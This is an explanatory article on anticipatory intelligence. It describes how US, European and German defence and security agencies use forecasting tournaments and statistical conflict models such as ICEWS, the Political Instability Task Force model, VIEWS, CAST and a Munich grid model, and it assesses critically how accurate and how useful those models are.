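# Anticipatory intelligence: how defence and security agencies use computer models to foresee crises and decide what to do

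## What is anticipatory intelligence?

Anticipatory intelligence is intelligence work meant to foresee developments early enough for a government to prevent a crisis or prepare for one. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which leads the US intelligence agencies, made it one of three basic missions in *The National Intelligence Strategy of the United States of America* (2014). The other two were strategic intelligence, meaning deep knowledge of lasting problems such as a rival's armed forces, and support for current operations.

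Agencies practised anticipatory intelligence before it had that name. During the Cold War, American agencies based warnings on whether Soviet units were loading ammunition or moving artillery forward, as the US Army adviser Collin Agee recalled in Trajectory Magazine's *The Missing Pieces*. Analysts can now sift far more material with computers, but they disagree about what to look for. Some want probabilities that can be checked afterwards, while others think the most important surprises will never yield them.

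### Forecasts that somebody can score

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) funds research for the agencies and runs no operations itself. Its web page *Anticipatory Intelligence* described the field as giving decision-makers timely and accurate forecasts of significant world events. Jason Matheny, then IARPA's director, said in C4ISRNET's *IARPA's high-stakes intelligence experiment* (2015) that anticipatory intelligence "means gaining a lead time on warning". Lead time is the interval between a warning and the event it warns of. A forecast is the probability that a defined event will happen by a stated date, such as a named government falling before the end of June. IARPA's programmes compared their forecasts with what then happened to measure lead time, false positives (forecast events that never happened) and false negatives (events that happened without a forecast).

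In one programme, Aggregative Contingent Estimation, more than 15,000 people made some two million forecasts over four years, about elections, treaties, weapons tests and wars between states. Five research teams competed to combine the answers into the best single probability for each question. IARPA scored them with the Brier rule, under which a perfect forecast scores 0 and complete certainty in the wrong outcome scores 2. Barbara Mellers, whose team took part, argued at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Forecasting and Anticipatory Thinking* (2018) that analysts can hardly learn to improve without such scores, because nobody can tell whether a new tool or training course has helped. One unexpected finding, according to Matheny, was that the most accurate participants were not necessarily specialists in the subject. They did well on tests of critical thinking and changed their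 minds when the facts changed.

One question was how likely the Islamic State was to attack Saudi Arabia or any of four other Arab states. A programme manager explained in FCW's *IARPA unveils work on predictive intelligence* (2014) that the pooled probability rose sharply around the Hajj pilgrimage, apparently because participants were passing on news reports of a threat. So a crowd can keep a probability up to date, but somebody first had to think of the Islamic State and write the question.

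### Foresight about what has not yet emerged

In *Coming to Terms with Anticipatory Intelligence*, Josh Kerbel (2019) defined anticipatory intelligence as foreseeing "potentially emergent developments" by looking at a situation as a whole. He was a researcher at the National Intelligence University, the intelligence agencies' college, and was interested in developments that nobody had yet thought to ask about.

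Kerbel starts by distinguishing complicated systems from complex ones. A complicated system has separable parts, and its outputs are proportional to its inputs, so an analyst can predict its behaviour fairly well by studying the parts. Kerbel thinks that the closed, self-contained Soviet Union was close to a complicated system, and that the agencies formed their habits by studying it. In a complex system the parts are so interconnected that a small act may have a huge effect or none, depending on when it happens. Such systems produce emergence, which is new behaviour that arises from many small interactions and that nobody could have found by studying the parts one at a time. Forecasting, as Kerbel uses the word, means extending established trends into the future. Because a trend must already exist to be extended, forecasting cannot predict emergent events. Analysts can still practise foresight,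 which means imagining how conditions could combine into several possible futures, without assigning each a probability. Kerbel thinks they should ask what a region is "ripe" for rather than try to predict what will trigger it.

He still sees a use for computers. Kerbel and Pike (2020), in *Anticipatory Intelligence and Adaptive Influence*, want analysts to build simulated societies, in which many artificial individuals and groups compete and adapt, and to test policies on them. Their example is a simulation of Long House Valley in Arizona, whose inhabitants abandoned it around 1300. The modellers could not reproduce the archaeological record until they gave the simulated people different life spans and different ages at childbirth. The simulation helped explain the past, but the modellers already knew what had happened. Kerbel and Pike themselves call such tools "understanding aids, not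 answer machines".

Kerbel's account of forecasting is the weak step in the argument. The good forecasters in IARPA's tournament weighed news, questioned their own reasoning and revised their forecasts, rather than simply extending past trends. Kerbel and Pike also compare societies to the weather, which nobody can predict beyond a certain point. But meteorologists publish reliable probabilities for the days before that point. How far ahead the point lies for coups and wars has to be measured, and cannot be worked out from complexity theory alone. IARPA has also been more ambitious than its scoring rules suggest. Defense One's *IARPA wants intel tools that can predict the future* (2016) reports that the agency invited proposals for forecasting "emergent phenomena" and rare events, which is exactly the kind of forecasting Kerbel rules out.

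ODNI never chose between the two views. In 2014 it promised to improve the agencies' ability to "foresee, forecast, and alert". In the 2019 edition of *The National Intelligence Strategy of the United States of America*, it wrote of "weak signals" and alternative futures, which seem to fit Kerbel's view, but also of "emerging trends", which he dismissed as mythical because a trend has already emerged. It listed foresight, forecasting and warning as ways of looking ahead, but described forecasting as "developing potential scenarios", which fits foresight much better. It also gave the agencies the task of reaching a common understanding of what anticipatory intelligence meant.

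ODNI had dropped the term by the *2023 National Intelligence Strategy* (2023), though it still wanted early warning, "strategic foresight" and models of how one crisis might set off others. In August 2025 ODNI announced the end of its Strategic Futures Group, which wrote a long-range report on global trends every four years, and accused the group of pushing a partisan agenda. It also moved the intelligence programmes of Kerbel's university to another institution and told IARPA to favour near-term problems over long-term concepts. IARPA has since started five AI programmes, according to *IARPA Unveils Five AI-Focused Research Programs to Advance Intelligence Capabilities* (Smith, 2026). In one of them, COSMIC, researchers are to combine commercial satellite data with public location data and build an AI agent that answers analysts' questions about the data.

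### The Arab uprisings as a test case

On 17 December 2010 a Tunisian street vendor, Mohamed Bouazizi, set himself on fire. Within two months protesters had driven out the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt. Kerbel treats the uprisings as the classic example of an emergent event, which nobody could have forecast but which analysts who looked at the region as a whole could have foreseen. IARPA, by contrast, set out to forecast such events. MeriTalk reported that the agency cited the Arab Spring as an example when it opened the competition for Mercury, a programme to forecast events from intercepted foreign communications.

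Leon Panetta, then director of the CIA, told Congress in February 2011 that some 400 intelligence reports over the previous year had pointed to the potential for revolt in the region, according to CBS News' *Spy Chiefs Defend Mideast Work But Miss Egypt Call*. He compared the task to seismology, in which experts can locate tremors but cannot predict when an earthquake will happen. Panetta was defending his own agency, and Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, had already publicly doubted whether policymakers had received timely analysis on Egypt, according to the committee's *Nomination of Stephanie O'Sullivan to Be Principal Deputy Director of National Intelligence* (2011).

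Outside government, a small group of complexity scientists had come close to doing what Kerbel recommends. Lagi, Bertrand and Bar-Yam (2011), in *The Food Crises and Political Instability in North Africa*, recount that their institute sent the US government a report on 13 December 2010, four days before Bouazizi's act, warning that food prices could cause unrest and political instability. They later found that food riots clustered above a value of 210 on the United Nations' food price index. Their evidence on the uprisings is weaker, because they identified the threshold only afterwards and, if the uprisings count as one event, the probability that they fell in a period of high prices by chance was just under 6%.

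So there were many warnings about conditions. It is less clear how a president could have used them, since a warning that revolt is possible somewhere in a region, at no particular time, can hardly turn out wrong and gives little guidance on where to act. Once the protests had begun, there was a well-defined question to answer: would Tunisia's president, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, still be in office at the end of January? The agencies got it wrong. Panetta said this was because everybody had assumed the dictator would crush the demonstrations. Scoring is good at exposing bad assumptions of that kind. Foresight was more useful than forecasting until the protests began, when the reverse became true.

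### From a satellite image to a minister's decision

A military build-up suits forecasting better than a revolution because everyone can agree on what question to ask. Suppose a country's neighbour begins to move troops toward their common border in late autumn. Satellites photograph tanks on railway wagons, a listening station picks up more radio traffic than usual, and a military attaché hears that army hospitals near the border are stocking blood. Each of these is an indicator, an observable sign that changes the probability of a crisis. The blood is probably a stronger indicator than the tanks, because an army on exercise needs tanks but has little need for stored blood. Mistakes can begin at this stage if the official directing the satellites picks the wrong stretch of border, or if the neighbour's commanders park dummy tanks where satellites will photograph them.

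The data then go into a computer model, which forecasts the probability that the neighbour's forces will cross the border before the end of the year. Its developers began with the base rate, which is how often comparable build-ups have ended in an attack. In this story most of them ended with the troops going home, so the probability starts low, and the model uses Bayes' rule to raise it based on the indicators. The developers may have chosen poor comparisons, or indicators that fit the innocent as well as the guilty. The data scientist Kirk Borne told Trajectory Magazine that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, officials who looked for the hijackers' pattern of about twenty young men from an Arab country travelling together on one-way tickets bought with one credit card might have ended up arresting Egypt's World Cup team. Models can also become outdated. The psychologist Gary Klein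 pointed out at the National Academies workshop that people must reset an algorithm built on historical trends when the situation changes. If the neighbour has a new ruler, for example, somebody has to notice that the old cases no longer apply.

The model's credibility depends on its calibration, meaning how closely its probabilities match how often the events occur. Developers cannot establish calibration from one border crisis. They need a long record of earlier forecasts in which, for example, about 30% of the build-ups given a 30% chance of ending in an attack did so.

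An analyst now reads the forecast alongside the attaché's report. She did not collect the data, and the statistician Alyson Wilson told the same workshop that intelligence analysts are generally unfamiliar with how their data came to exist. She may therefore conclude that a sector is empty when cloud had blocked the satellite's view. She may also notice something the developers never thought to include, such as missing field kitchens that should have arrived by now. She can also do some foresight herself by considering how the crisis might develop. The neighbour might want a concession and go home once it has one, or two nervous patrols might start a war that neither capital planned. Her own worst error would be the one Panetta described, relying on an assumption so widely shared that nobody examines it.

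The analyst's judgement goes into a written assessment, which editors and senior officials revise. The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, has described plans for AI "coworkers" that help analysts draft and edit their judgements, according to ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026). If the analyst must approve the text before it goes out, she is a human in the loop, meaning that the next step cannot happen without her consent. The editors may replace the model's probability with a word, which readers may interpret differently. When Mellers' team asked the best forecasters from IARPA's tournament what the official terms of likelihood meant, the ranges they gave were on average twice as wide as the official ones. Senior officials can also weaken a correct judgement. Klein described an analyst who realised, a few years before German reunification, that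 it could happen. His superiors published the idea with so many caveats that little of it remained, and reunification surprised everyone.

A minister who reads that there is "a realistic possibility of attack" may take it to mean that there will be no attack, or that war is coming. He also has to compare the warning's lead time with the time he needs to respond, because a warning that arrives a week before the attack is little help if the reserves need a month to mobilise. Suppose he reinforces the border and the neighbour's troops go home. Critics in parliament call the warning a false alarm, but they are right only if the troops would have gone home without the reinforcements, which nobody can observe. A scorer who only compares forecasts with events, as IARPA's programmes did, would record a false positive either way, and so would count a warning that prevented a war as an error.

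All this assumes that the danger is a known risk. The officials have a record of past build-ups, broadly agree on which ones are similar to this one, and can settle on a probability even if they dislike it. Suppose instead that the neighbour's ruler has died, rival generals each command part of the force at the border, and no one abroad knows who gives the orders. One analyst thinks a civil war is starting and another thinks one of the generals is bluffing, while the ministers cannot agree on whether losing a province would be worse than fighting for it. This is deep uncertainty, in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. The computer will still produce an equally precise probability, but the minister would do better to set it aside and look for a course of action that turns out tolerably whichever analyst is right.

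## Which defence and security agencies use predictive models, and for what?

The model in the border story would have been unusual in practice. Strategic warning means telling decision-makers about a serious threat early enough for them to change the outcome. As of April 2025, people did most of this work in the United States and Britain. For *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) interviewed officials, academics and companies in both countries and found that the agencies used AI tools for particular jobs but had not adopted them on a large scale.

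They also found that forecasts become less detailed the further ahead they look. The longest-range models look up to two years ahead and give each country a risk score. Models that forecast the outcome of an expected event, such as an election, work over weeks or months. Models that forecast where something will happen usually look a week ahead or less, and their users apply them to small areas such as the Taiwan Strait. An official might therefore use a two-year score to decide which embassy needs more analysts, but a general cannot use it to decide where to send a battalion. Even the official may learn little from the score because, as Balakrishnan and colleagues remark, most policymakers already know that Niger is less stable than Denmark.

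### Minutes to days

Forecasts about battles cover the shortest periods. In 2005 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US armed forces, tested a system called RAID in simulated street fighting between infantry and insurgents. The software had a three-dimensional map of the city, including doors and windows, and received the position and strength of every unit. Every 15 minutes the game stopped, and the commander received a forecast of the enemy's moves over the next half hour, with suggestions for his own. *Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) reports that each commander played the same scenario twice, several days apart, once with RAID and once with four experienced staff officers. The five wargamers who played the insurgents could not tell whether the commander was working with RAID or with the staff officers.

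RAID earned the higher score in 11 of 18 pairs of games. This is weak evidence that it was better than the staff, because if the two had been equally good, RAID would still have won at least 11 pairs about a quarter of the time. Matching the staff would have been useful enough, since a commander at that level normally has no such staff. A more serious reservation is that both sides knew where everybody was. DARPA planned to cut the initial intelligence to about 25% in later tests, which would be closer to what a real commander faces. The results also come from the programme's own team.

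The US military used a system called Raven Sentry to predict Taliban attacks in Afghanistan. Balakrishnan and colleagues cite it as a demonstration of what AI can do for warning, along with the company Rhombus Power, which reportedly predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine. They took both examples from press reports, and they do not say how many attacks Raven Sentry predicted correctly, how many it missed, or how many of its predictions were false alarms. Outsiders cannot judge the system without those numbers. In a province with an attack most weeks, a model that predicted one every week would usually be right, but commanders would learn nothing from it.

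The Global Information Dominance Experiments had a wider scope. US Northern Command, which defends North America, ran the third of them in July 2021 with all 11 combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American forces in a region or in a field such as space. In the scenario, a rival on the scale of China or Russia threatened a supply route such as the Panama Canal. The participants pooled data from satellites, radar, undersea sensors, intelligence and commercial suppliers. General Glen VanHerck, who led the command, gave an example in Defense One's *AI Gives ‘Days of Advanced’ Warning in Recent NORTHCOM Networked Warfare Experiment* (2021). Software learns how many cars usually stand in a car park near a rival's site and alerts somebody when the number changes, and that person can then point a satellite there. In the last stage, according to Air University, the participants tried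 a tool called Matchmaker, which proposed ways to deter the rival or defend against it.

VanHerck said that all this gave him days of warning, which he could use to move forces, send a public message or telephone the other side, according to the transcript in Military Online's *NORTHCOM Commander Gen. Glen D. VanHerck Conducts Press Briefing* (2021). He also said that people still made every decision. Some gain in lead time is plausible even if the software predicts nothing. VanHerck said that analysts might never have looked at some of the satellite images that the system now processed within minutes, and that about 98% of the data from the radar chain across northern Canada and Alaska had previously gone unanalysed. Reading the data sooner is a real improvement, but somebody still has to work out what an indicator such as a full car park means. Much of the experiment is classified, according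 to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Exercise Tests DOD's Integrated Deterrence* (2021), so an outsider cannot find out how many of the alerts were meaningful.

According to Defense One, Northern Command tried in 2020 to predict shortages and possible new centres of coronavirus infection in the United States, so that it could place supplies there in advance. It combined data from retailers with reports that troops entered on tablets.

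### Weeks to months

The Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS) was DARPA's most expensive attempt to forecast crises. It cost $40 million between 2007 and 2011 and was the largest quantitative study of conflict since the 1970s, according to *Quantitative Forecasting of Political Conflict* (Schrodt, 2013), a talk to a State Department intelligence workshop. US Pacific Command staff were to be the first users, so the developers started with the 29 larger countries in the command's area, from Madagascar to Japan.

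For a DARPA project, software processed millions of news stories and turned sentences into records of who had done what to whom, such as a government threatening an opposition party. It got just over 70% of these records right, while the best human coders manage about 80%. The modellers added facts about each country, including its elections, its trade and the number of ethnic groups shut out of power. For every country and month, they then estimated separate probabilities of rebellion, insurgency, ethnic violence, a domestic political crisis and an international crisis. A team at Duke University built models for the project that forecast three months ahead, rather than the 6 to 24 months DARPA had wanted.

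*Stepping into the Future* (Ward, Metternich and colleagues, 2012) reports the Duke team's scores on a measure called AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen month with a crisis than to a randomly chosen month without one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. On data the team had held back from the models, the five scores ranged from 0.92 to 0.98.

There are two reasons to discount these very high scores. First, Ward and colleagues admitted that they had tuned the models to do well on the held-back data too. For a cleaner test, they forecast insurgencies for the first three months of 2011, using data that had not existed when they built the model. It gave the highest probabilities to the Philippines and India, and both did have insurgencies. Second, the models forecast whether a crisis will be under way, and most crises under way in one month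 continue into the next. Both countries were already fighting Maoist guerrillas, so copying the previous month's list would also have got them right. A simple rule like this is called a naive benchmark, and a model has to beat it to be useful.

DARPA also set its own targets, which required that at least 80% of all predictions be correct (accuracy), that the models predict at least 80% of the crises that occurred (recall), and that at least 75% of the crises they predicted occur (precision). Schrodt reproduces a DARPA chart on which the team led by Lockheed Martin, the arms manufacturer, beat the targets for three of the five types of crisis (rebellion, insurgency and ethnic violence). He also forecast some of the same events six months ahead, using a public database of news events that his university had helped to create. His forecasts of international conflict in 2007 and 2008 were 95%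 accurate but missed more than a third of the conflicts. Most countries are not in an international conflict in most months, so a model can make many correct predictions by forecasting peace.

Pacific Command and Southern Command tried ICEWS in 2010 and 2011, and Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, began to build parts of it into its planning network. By 2015 the system covered 177 countries and had become a "program of record", meaning it had a regular place in the defence budget. There was also a classified version. These details come from *Data Analytics Programs Help Predict Global Unrest*, an article in the magazine of AFCEA, an association for military communications. Outside researchers can download the event data from a public archive at Harvard but cannot check the classified forecasts.

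Mark Hoffman, a manager at Lockheed Martin, told AFCEA about ICEWS's best-known success, a forecast of a possible domestic crisis in Paraguay three months before parliament removed the president in June 2012. The hurried impeachment surprised most governments. Judging the forecast would require knowing how many other countries had a similar warning that spring and stayed calm. Hoffman named no official who did anything differently because of it. In the best-known complaint against ICEWS, *Wired* criticised it in 2011 for missing the Arab uprisings, but Predictive Heuristics' *Prediction versus Explanation?* (2013) points out that it covered only Asia at the time.

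ICEWS drew on published news, not social media. IARPA's EMBERS system applied machine learning to social media to forecast civil unrest. Social media suits that purpose because people often announce protests online before holding them, but relying on it has probably become riskier since. Jack Rooney, who runs an intelligence firm in Dubai, says in The Economist's *AI models are being used to predict conflict* that disinformation campaigns are now making social media less useful for prediction.

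### Years ahead

The longest-running American effort is the Political Instability Task Force, a group of academics whom the CIA has funded since the mid-1990s. According to Schrodt, the government has actively used the task force's forecasts since about 2005. Outsiders can check this work better than any of the systems above, because Goldstone, Bates and colleagues (2010) released their data and the script that runs the model in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*.

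The model forecasts, two years ahead, whether a stable country will suffer a civil war, a collapse of democracy or of the state, or a mass killing by its government. It uses only four facts: the country's type of regime, its infant mortality, whether at least four of its neighbours are at war, and whether the state discriminates against a minority. Regime type matters most. The odds of instability were more than 30 times higher in partial democracies split between hostile factions than in full autocracies. The team also tried dozens of other variables and more complex methods, including neural networks, but these improved the forecasts very little.

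The team reported an accuracy of over 80%, a figure people often quote without explaining how it was calculated. Outbreaks of instability occurred in only 1.9% of the roughly 7,500 country-years in the data (a country-year is one country observed for one year). So the team borrowed a method from medicine, where researchers studying a rare disease compare patients with similar healthy people. For each of 117 outbreaks, the team picked three countries from the same region that had stayed stable that year, which made 351 comparison cases. The model correctly classified 80.3% of the outbreaks and 81.8% of the stable cases.

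In this sample, one case in four is an outbreak. The model flagged about 94 of the 117 outbreaks and wrongly flagged about 64 stable cases, so some 60% of its warnings were right. In the real world there are about fifty stable country-years for every outbreak, so a model that wrongly flags a fifth of the stable cases will produce far more wrong warnings than right ones, even though it tells the two kinds of case apart just as well as before. The sample was also easier than reality because the team took stable cases only from countries that had been calm for years before and stayed calm for years afterwards. This left out many of the borderline countries that an analyst would most like help with.

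Goldstone and colleagues ran a realistic test in which they used the model to rank every eligible country in the world each year from 1995 to 2004, as an analyst might have, and treated the top fifth as warnings. The warnings covered 18 of the 21 outbreaks. They also covered 233 country-years in which no outbreak occurred, so about 7% of the warnings came true in the year forecast. An analyst would have had a list of about 25 countries each year, of which roughly two fell into crisis. Overall, 81% of the classifications were correct. Forecasting stability for every country in every year would have been correct 98% of the time but would have missed every outbreak.

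The value of a list like hers depends on what an agency does with it. Twenty-five countries are too many to send troops to, but an agency could easily ask for a closer look at each. Some of the false alarms may have been early warnings, since the team estimated that almost half the countries entering the highest-risk tenth would see an outbreak within five years. The test was not entirely fair, though, because the team chose the four variables after seeing most of the years that the imaginary analyst was supposed to know nothing about. Only four of the outbreaks were new to the team, and for three of these the model had put the country in the highest-risk fifth.

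Other models also predict rare events poorly. *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future* (Ward, Metternich and colleagues, 2013) applied one of the most cited academic models of civil war to the years 2000 to 2009. Two scholars had built the model to explain wars rather than to forecast them. Its predictions were correct about 79% of the time, but about 95% of the civil wars it predicted did not break out.

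### Who uses these models today

The European Union has the best-documented process for turning long-range forecasts into decisions. Its diplomatic service has run a conflict early warning system since 2012. Each year a statistical model, the Global Conflict Risk Index, ranks countries outside the EU by their risk of violence over the next one to four years. Countries already at war, such as Yemen, rank highest, so officials add expert judgement and intelligence reports to cover what the model leaves out. Senior managers then receive a list of 20 countries and choose 10 for preventive work, considering the EU's interests and influence in each. These details come from *Improving the EU conflict early warning system for more effective prevention*, a study by the EU's own security research institute, EUISS.

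The institute thinks the lead time suits the purpose. A programme for schools or youth employment takes years to have any effect, so the people who run one would have no use for a forecast for next month. For shorter-term warnings, the EU has added a regular review by analysts, which looks six months ahead, and was developing a second model for regions within countries. The developers set that model to produce too many warnings rather than too few.

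The EU system is weakest at turning warnings into action. EU delegations in the chosen countries have to report on what they do, but they usually get no extra money and don't have to follow the recommendations. EUISS notes that EU spending on preventing conflict in Burkina Faso rose only from 2016, after the crisis there had begun. The EU also keeps its list of ten secret, so outsiders can't compare its spending with its warnings. The intended users of the forecasts may also not be very familiar with the tools. *The Future of Conflict Early Warning* (Schvitz, Corbane and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey for an EU workshop in March 2025, in which most of the policymakers who replied said they regularly used quantitative data, but few had taken up AI tools. Respondents complained of too little access, training and time, and doubted the quality of the data.

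Several European bodies get forecasts from outside suppliers. The EU's diplomatic service also uses VIEWS, a model run from the Peace Research Institute Oslo. The Dutch foreign ministry uses forecasts from CAST, which cover up to six months ahead and are produced by ACLED, a non-profit conflict monitor. The Economist reports both cases but does not say what either body has decided as a result. Håvard Hegre, who leads VIEWS, has trained NATO officials to use it, but this does not show that NATO relies on it. Corrado Scognamillo, who works on crisis risk at the UN Development Programme, told The Economist that his team finds only three public models useful, including VIEWS and CAST, and only where fighting has already begun.

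In Germany, researchers at the armed forces' university in Munich are building a "prediction hub" for the defence ministry. In spring 2026 they were adding analysis of images from satellites, drones and surveillance cameras, hoping to detect signs of unrest in traffic and in how crowds gather and disperse. The hub is too new to have a record of results. The university's crisis early warning centre (CCEW) seems cautious, since its *Conflict Early Warning in Times of Power Competition* (2026) announces a symposium on "limits and challenges". Other defence ministries are buying data for their own models. Rooney's firm compiles databases from a network of human sources, and he says some of his ministry clients plan to use them in this way.

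Most publicly available British work still consists of proposals. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, and an American think tank jointly produced the study by Balakrishnan and colleagues. The researchers expect British analysts to care more than American ones about medium-sized powers and civil wars, particularly in the Commonwealth, because Britain's role as a financial centre exposes it to trouble in many places. Models could help most in countries that few analysts watch. The researchers recommend that the two governments first collect consistent data on tens of thousands of past conflicts and crises, since most existing collections hold no more than a few hundred. The governments would then give analysts a set of competing models, and only later attempt a single simulation of how wars break out.

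American agencies have cut back some of their older ways of looking ahead. ODNI has closed its Strategic Futures Group, and RAND, a think tank that does much of its work for the US government, has closed its crowd forecasting programme. The programme began at Georgetown University and moved to the University of Maryland before RAND took it over. Its 3,433 forecasters made about 200,000 forecasts on 409 questions about geopolitics, technology and policy, 298 of which have been scored. RAND gives no reason for the closure, but it has kept the questions, the crowd's forecasts and the rankings online, so researchers can still compare newer methods with them. In February 2026 it finished an AI forecasting system, Integrated Strategic Forecasting, and IARPA's newest programmes are also about AI. The agencies seem to be moving towards questions about the nearer future and away from human crowds,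 though two closures are weak evidence of a trend.

Far less is public about China and Russia. In the 1980s the KGB's RYaN programme used a computer to help judge whether the West was preparing a nuclear attack. Balakrishnan and colleagues write that America's adversaries are investing heavily in AI and expect them to apply it to warning, but this doesn't show which ministries in Beijing or Moscow use models, or for what. Schrodt had the same worry in 2013, when he told an audience of State Department analysts that somebody should study how to fit probabilities into government decisions, "preferably before the Chinese do".

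## How does a statistical model turn past violence into a forecast?

Daniel Racek, the chief data scientist on the German defence ministry's prediction hub, also helped to build a conflict model whose code is public. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2026) explains how the model works. It forecasts how many people will die in fighting each month in small squares of Africa and the Middle East. The team, from the armed forces' university in Munich, entered it in a public challenge organised by VIEWS, where it came first among the entries at this level of detail.

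### The grid and the missing months

The map is a grid of 13,110 cells, each half a degree of latitude by half a degree of longitude, or about 55 kilometres on a side at the equator. For every cell and every month since January 1990, the team had the number of people killed in fighting that involved at least one government. These counts come from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a Swedish university project that records organised violence around the world. The data for the first test run to October 2017 and cover 4,378,740 cell-months, nearly all with zero deaths. In an average month, fewer than 0.4% of the cells, or about fifty, had any deaths from this fighting.

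The predictors cover each cell's history of violence, geography, natural resources, population, climate and vegetation, and to some extent its economy. Most of them change too slowly to help predict when violence will occur. A mountain range may help explain why one district is more violent than another, but not why violence there rises in a particular month. Economic figures often exist only for whole countries and whole years. Recent violence is often the only predictor that is both local and up to date, so forecasts rely heavily on it. Katayoun Kishi, the chief data scientist at ACLED, told The Economist that the best predictor of conflict is past conflict.

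Forecasters also have to work without data from the most recent months. In the challenge, the data ended in April 2024 and the forecasts ran from July 2024 to June 2025, so a war that broke out in May 2024 would not have appeared in the data. The team trained a separate model for each number of months ahead, from three to fourteen. To train the fourteen-month model, they paired the facts about a cell in one month with the deaths there fourteen months later. This meant discarding some recent history. With data up to October 2017, the latest usable starting month was August 2016, because the deaths fourteen months after September 2016 were not yet known.

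### Trees and forests

The team built all these models from decision trees. A decision tree is a set of yes-or-no questions in which each answer determines the next question. For example, the first question might be whether anyone died in fighting in the cell during the past six months. If so, the next might be whether more than 100,000 people live there. After several questions, past cell-months with the same answers end up in the same group. If people were later killed in 30 of the 200 cell-months in a group, any new cell that falls into that group gets a 15% probability of deaths.

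Software chooses the questions in a decision tree. It tries a large number of them, keeps the one that best separates the deadly cell-months from the peaceful ones, and then repeats the search inside each group. If this goes on too long, the groups become so small that they reflect coincidences, such as a run of killings in cells that happened to get 41 millimetres of rain. A random forest reduces this problem by growing many trees, each from a different random sample of the data, and by considering only a random selection of predictors at each question. Different trees pick up different coincidences, so averaging their probabilities cancels many of them out and keeps the patterns that most trees share.

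Trees are useful because predictors often matter only in combination. A drought might raise the risk of fighting only where an armed group is already active, and a tree can represent this with two successive questions. The team also tried logistic regression, a standard method that in its simplest form adds up a separate effect for each predictor, but it performed two to three times worse. Large neural networks have not yet performed as well as hoped in conflict forecasting, and Mittermaier and colleagues suspect that conflict is too rare to provide enough training data.

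### Will anyone die, and if so how many?

Because so many cell-months have no deaths, a model trained to predict the number of deaths directly would learn mostly to forecast zero. The team therefore split the task in two, using what statisticians call a hurdle model. A classifier estimates the probability that anyone will be killed, which is the hurdle. A second model estimates how many people will die if anyone does. The team trained this second model only on the deadly cell-months, at most about 17,500 of the 4.4 million. The split also makes sense because the causes of an outbreak may differ from the causes of a high death toll.

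For the classifier, the software chose between a random forest and boosted trees, each grown to correct the errors of those before it. The forest scored slightly better on the team's measure, which gives no credit for correctly forecast zeros. For the death toll, a boosted method called NGBoost performed best three times out of four. It produces a probability curve on which small tolls are likely and very large ones are possible but rare.

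The last step combines the classifier's probability with the death-toll curve. Suppose the classifier gives a cell a 7% probability of any deaths. The software draws 70 numbers at random from the curve, perhaps 1, 3, 3, 12 and so on up to 200, and adds 930 zeros. These 1,000 numbers are the forecast. A user who wants the probability of more than 25 deaths counts the numbers above 25 and divides by 1,000. Multiplying every toll on the curve by 7% instead would produce fractions of a death and turn a small chance of a massacre into near certainty of slight violence.

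Most of the draws are zeros even where fighting is common, and the most likely number of deaths is above zero only in the deadliest cells. The model is better at identifying dangerous places than at predicting when violence will occur, because its forecast for a cell changes little from month to month while real violence comes in bursts. Mittermaier and colleagues show two typical mistakes. In a Cameroonian cell near the Nigerian border, more than 99% of the draws were zeros, but a significant number of people died. Another cell had a noticeable share of draws above zero but stayed quiet. Such cells usually lie close to active fighting, where the model raises its risk estimate for the whole area but can't identify the cells in which people will die.

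### Why a single number is not enough

*The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) compares two forecasts that both average 1.2 deaths. One gives a 99% probability of no deaths and a 1% probability of 120. The other gives a 40% probability of no deaths and a 60% probability of two. (The paper has "one fatality" instead of two, but that would make the average 0.6.) A planner deciding where to keep a field hospital in reserve would treat places with these two forecasts very differently, but the average doesn't show the difference. The most likely number of deaths is no more useful, because it is zero in almost every cell, even just before a war.

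An average forecast can also fall between the likely outcomes. PRIO (2025), the institute behind VIEWS, forecast 28,300 battle deaths in Ukraine for 2026, when UCDP had already recorded 59,600 for 2025. The forecast takes into account the possibility that the war ends during the year. If it ends early, the true number should be far lower than 28,300, and if it goes on as before, far higher. PRIO adds that its forecasts tend to be low in general. An army medical service that stocked up for the average might have too many supplies if the war ended early and too few if it continued.

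Planners care most about the extreme outcomes in a distribution, but these are the hardest to estimate from draws. An outcome with a probability of one in a thousand may appear once among 1,000 draws, or not at all. Hegre and colleagues tested this with simulated forecasts and found that estimates from 1,000 draws quickly became unreliable outside the middle 90% of the distribution. The draws also mix two kinds of uncertainty. A 5% risk may mean that violence breaks out 5% of the time in cells like this one, or that the forecasters know very little about this cell. If they know very little, it might be sensible to send somebody to find out more. Mittermaier and colleagues do not try to separate the two kinds of uncertainty, and say that the line between them is blurred in conflict data.

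### How VIEWS and CAST differ

VIEWS forecasts the same thing as the Munich model, deaths in fighting that involves a government, but over a much longer period. According to PRIO's *VIEWS*, its monthly forecasts run from 1 to 36 months ahead and include the probability that violence will pass certain thresholds. Uppsala University, PRIO's partner in the project, says it covers every country and has grid cells for Africa and the Middle East. The public code of VIEWS shows that the forecast combines several smaller models, each with its own inputs and algorithm. PRIO knows that the British, German and Canadian governments use the results but, according to its *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), rarely learns how.

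CAST counts violent events, regardless of how many people they kill. According to ACLED's *CAST methodology*, the system forecasts the number of battles, explosions and attacks on civilians in each province over the next six four-week periods, and ACLED updates it every week. Like the Munich model, it uses boosted trees. The software makes separate forecasts for provinces, countries and the world, then adjusts them as little as possible so that the provincial forecasts add up to the national ones.

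| | Munich model | VIEWS | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | Deaths in fighting that involves a government | Deaths in fighting that involves a government | Battles, explosions and attacks on civilians |
| Source of the counts | UCDP | UCDP | ACLED |
| Places | Half-degree cells in Africa and the Middle East | All countries, plus half-degree cells in Africa and the Middle East | Provinces, countries and the world |
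| Time unit | Month | Month | Four weeks |
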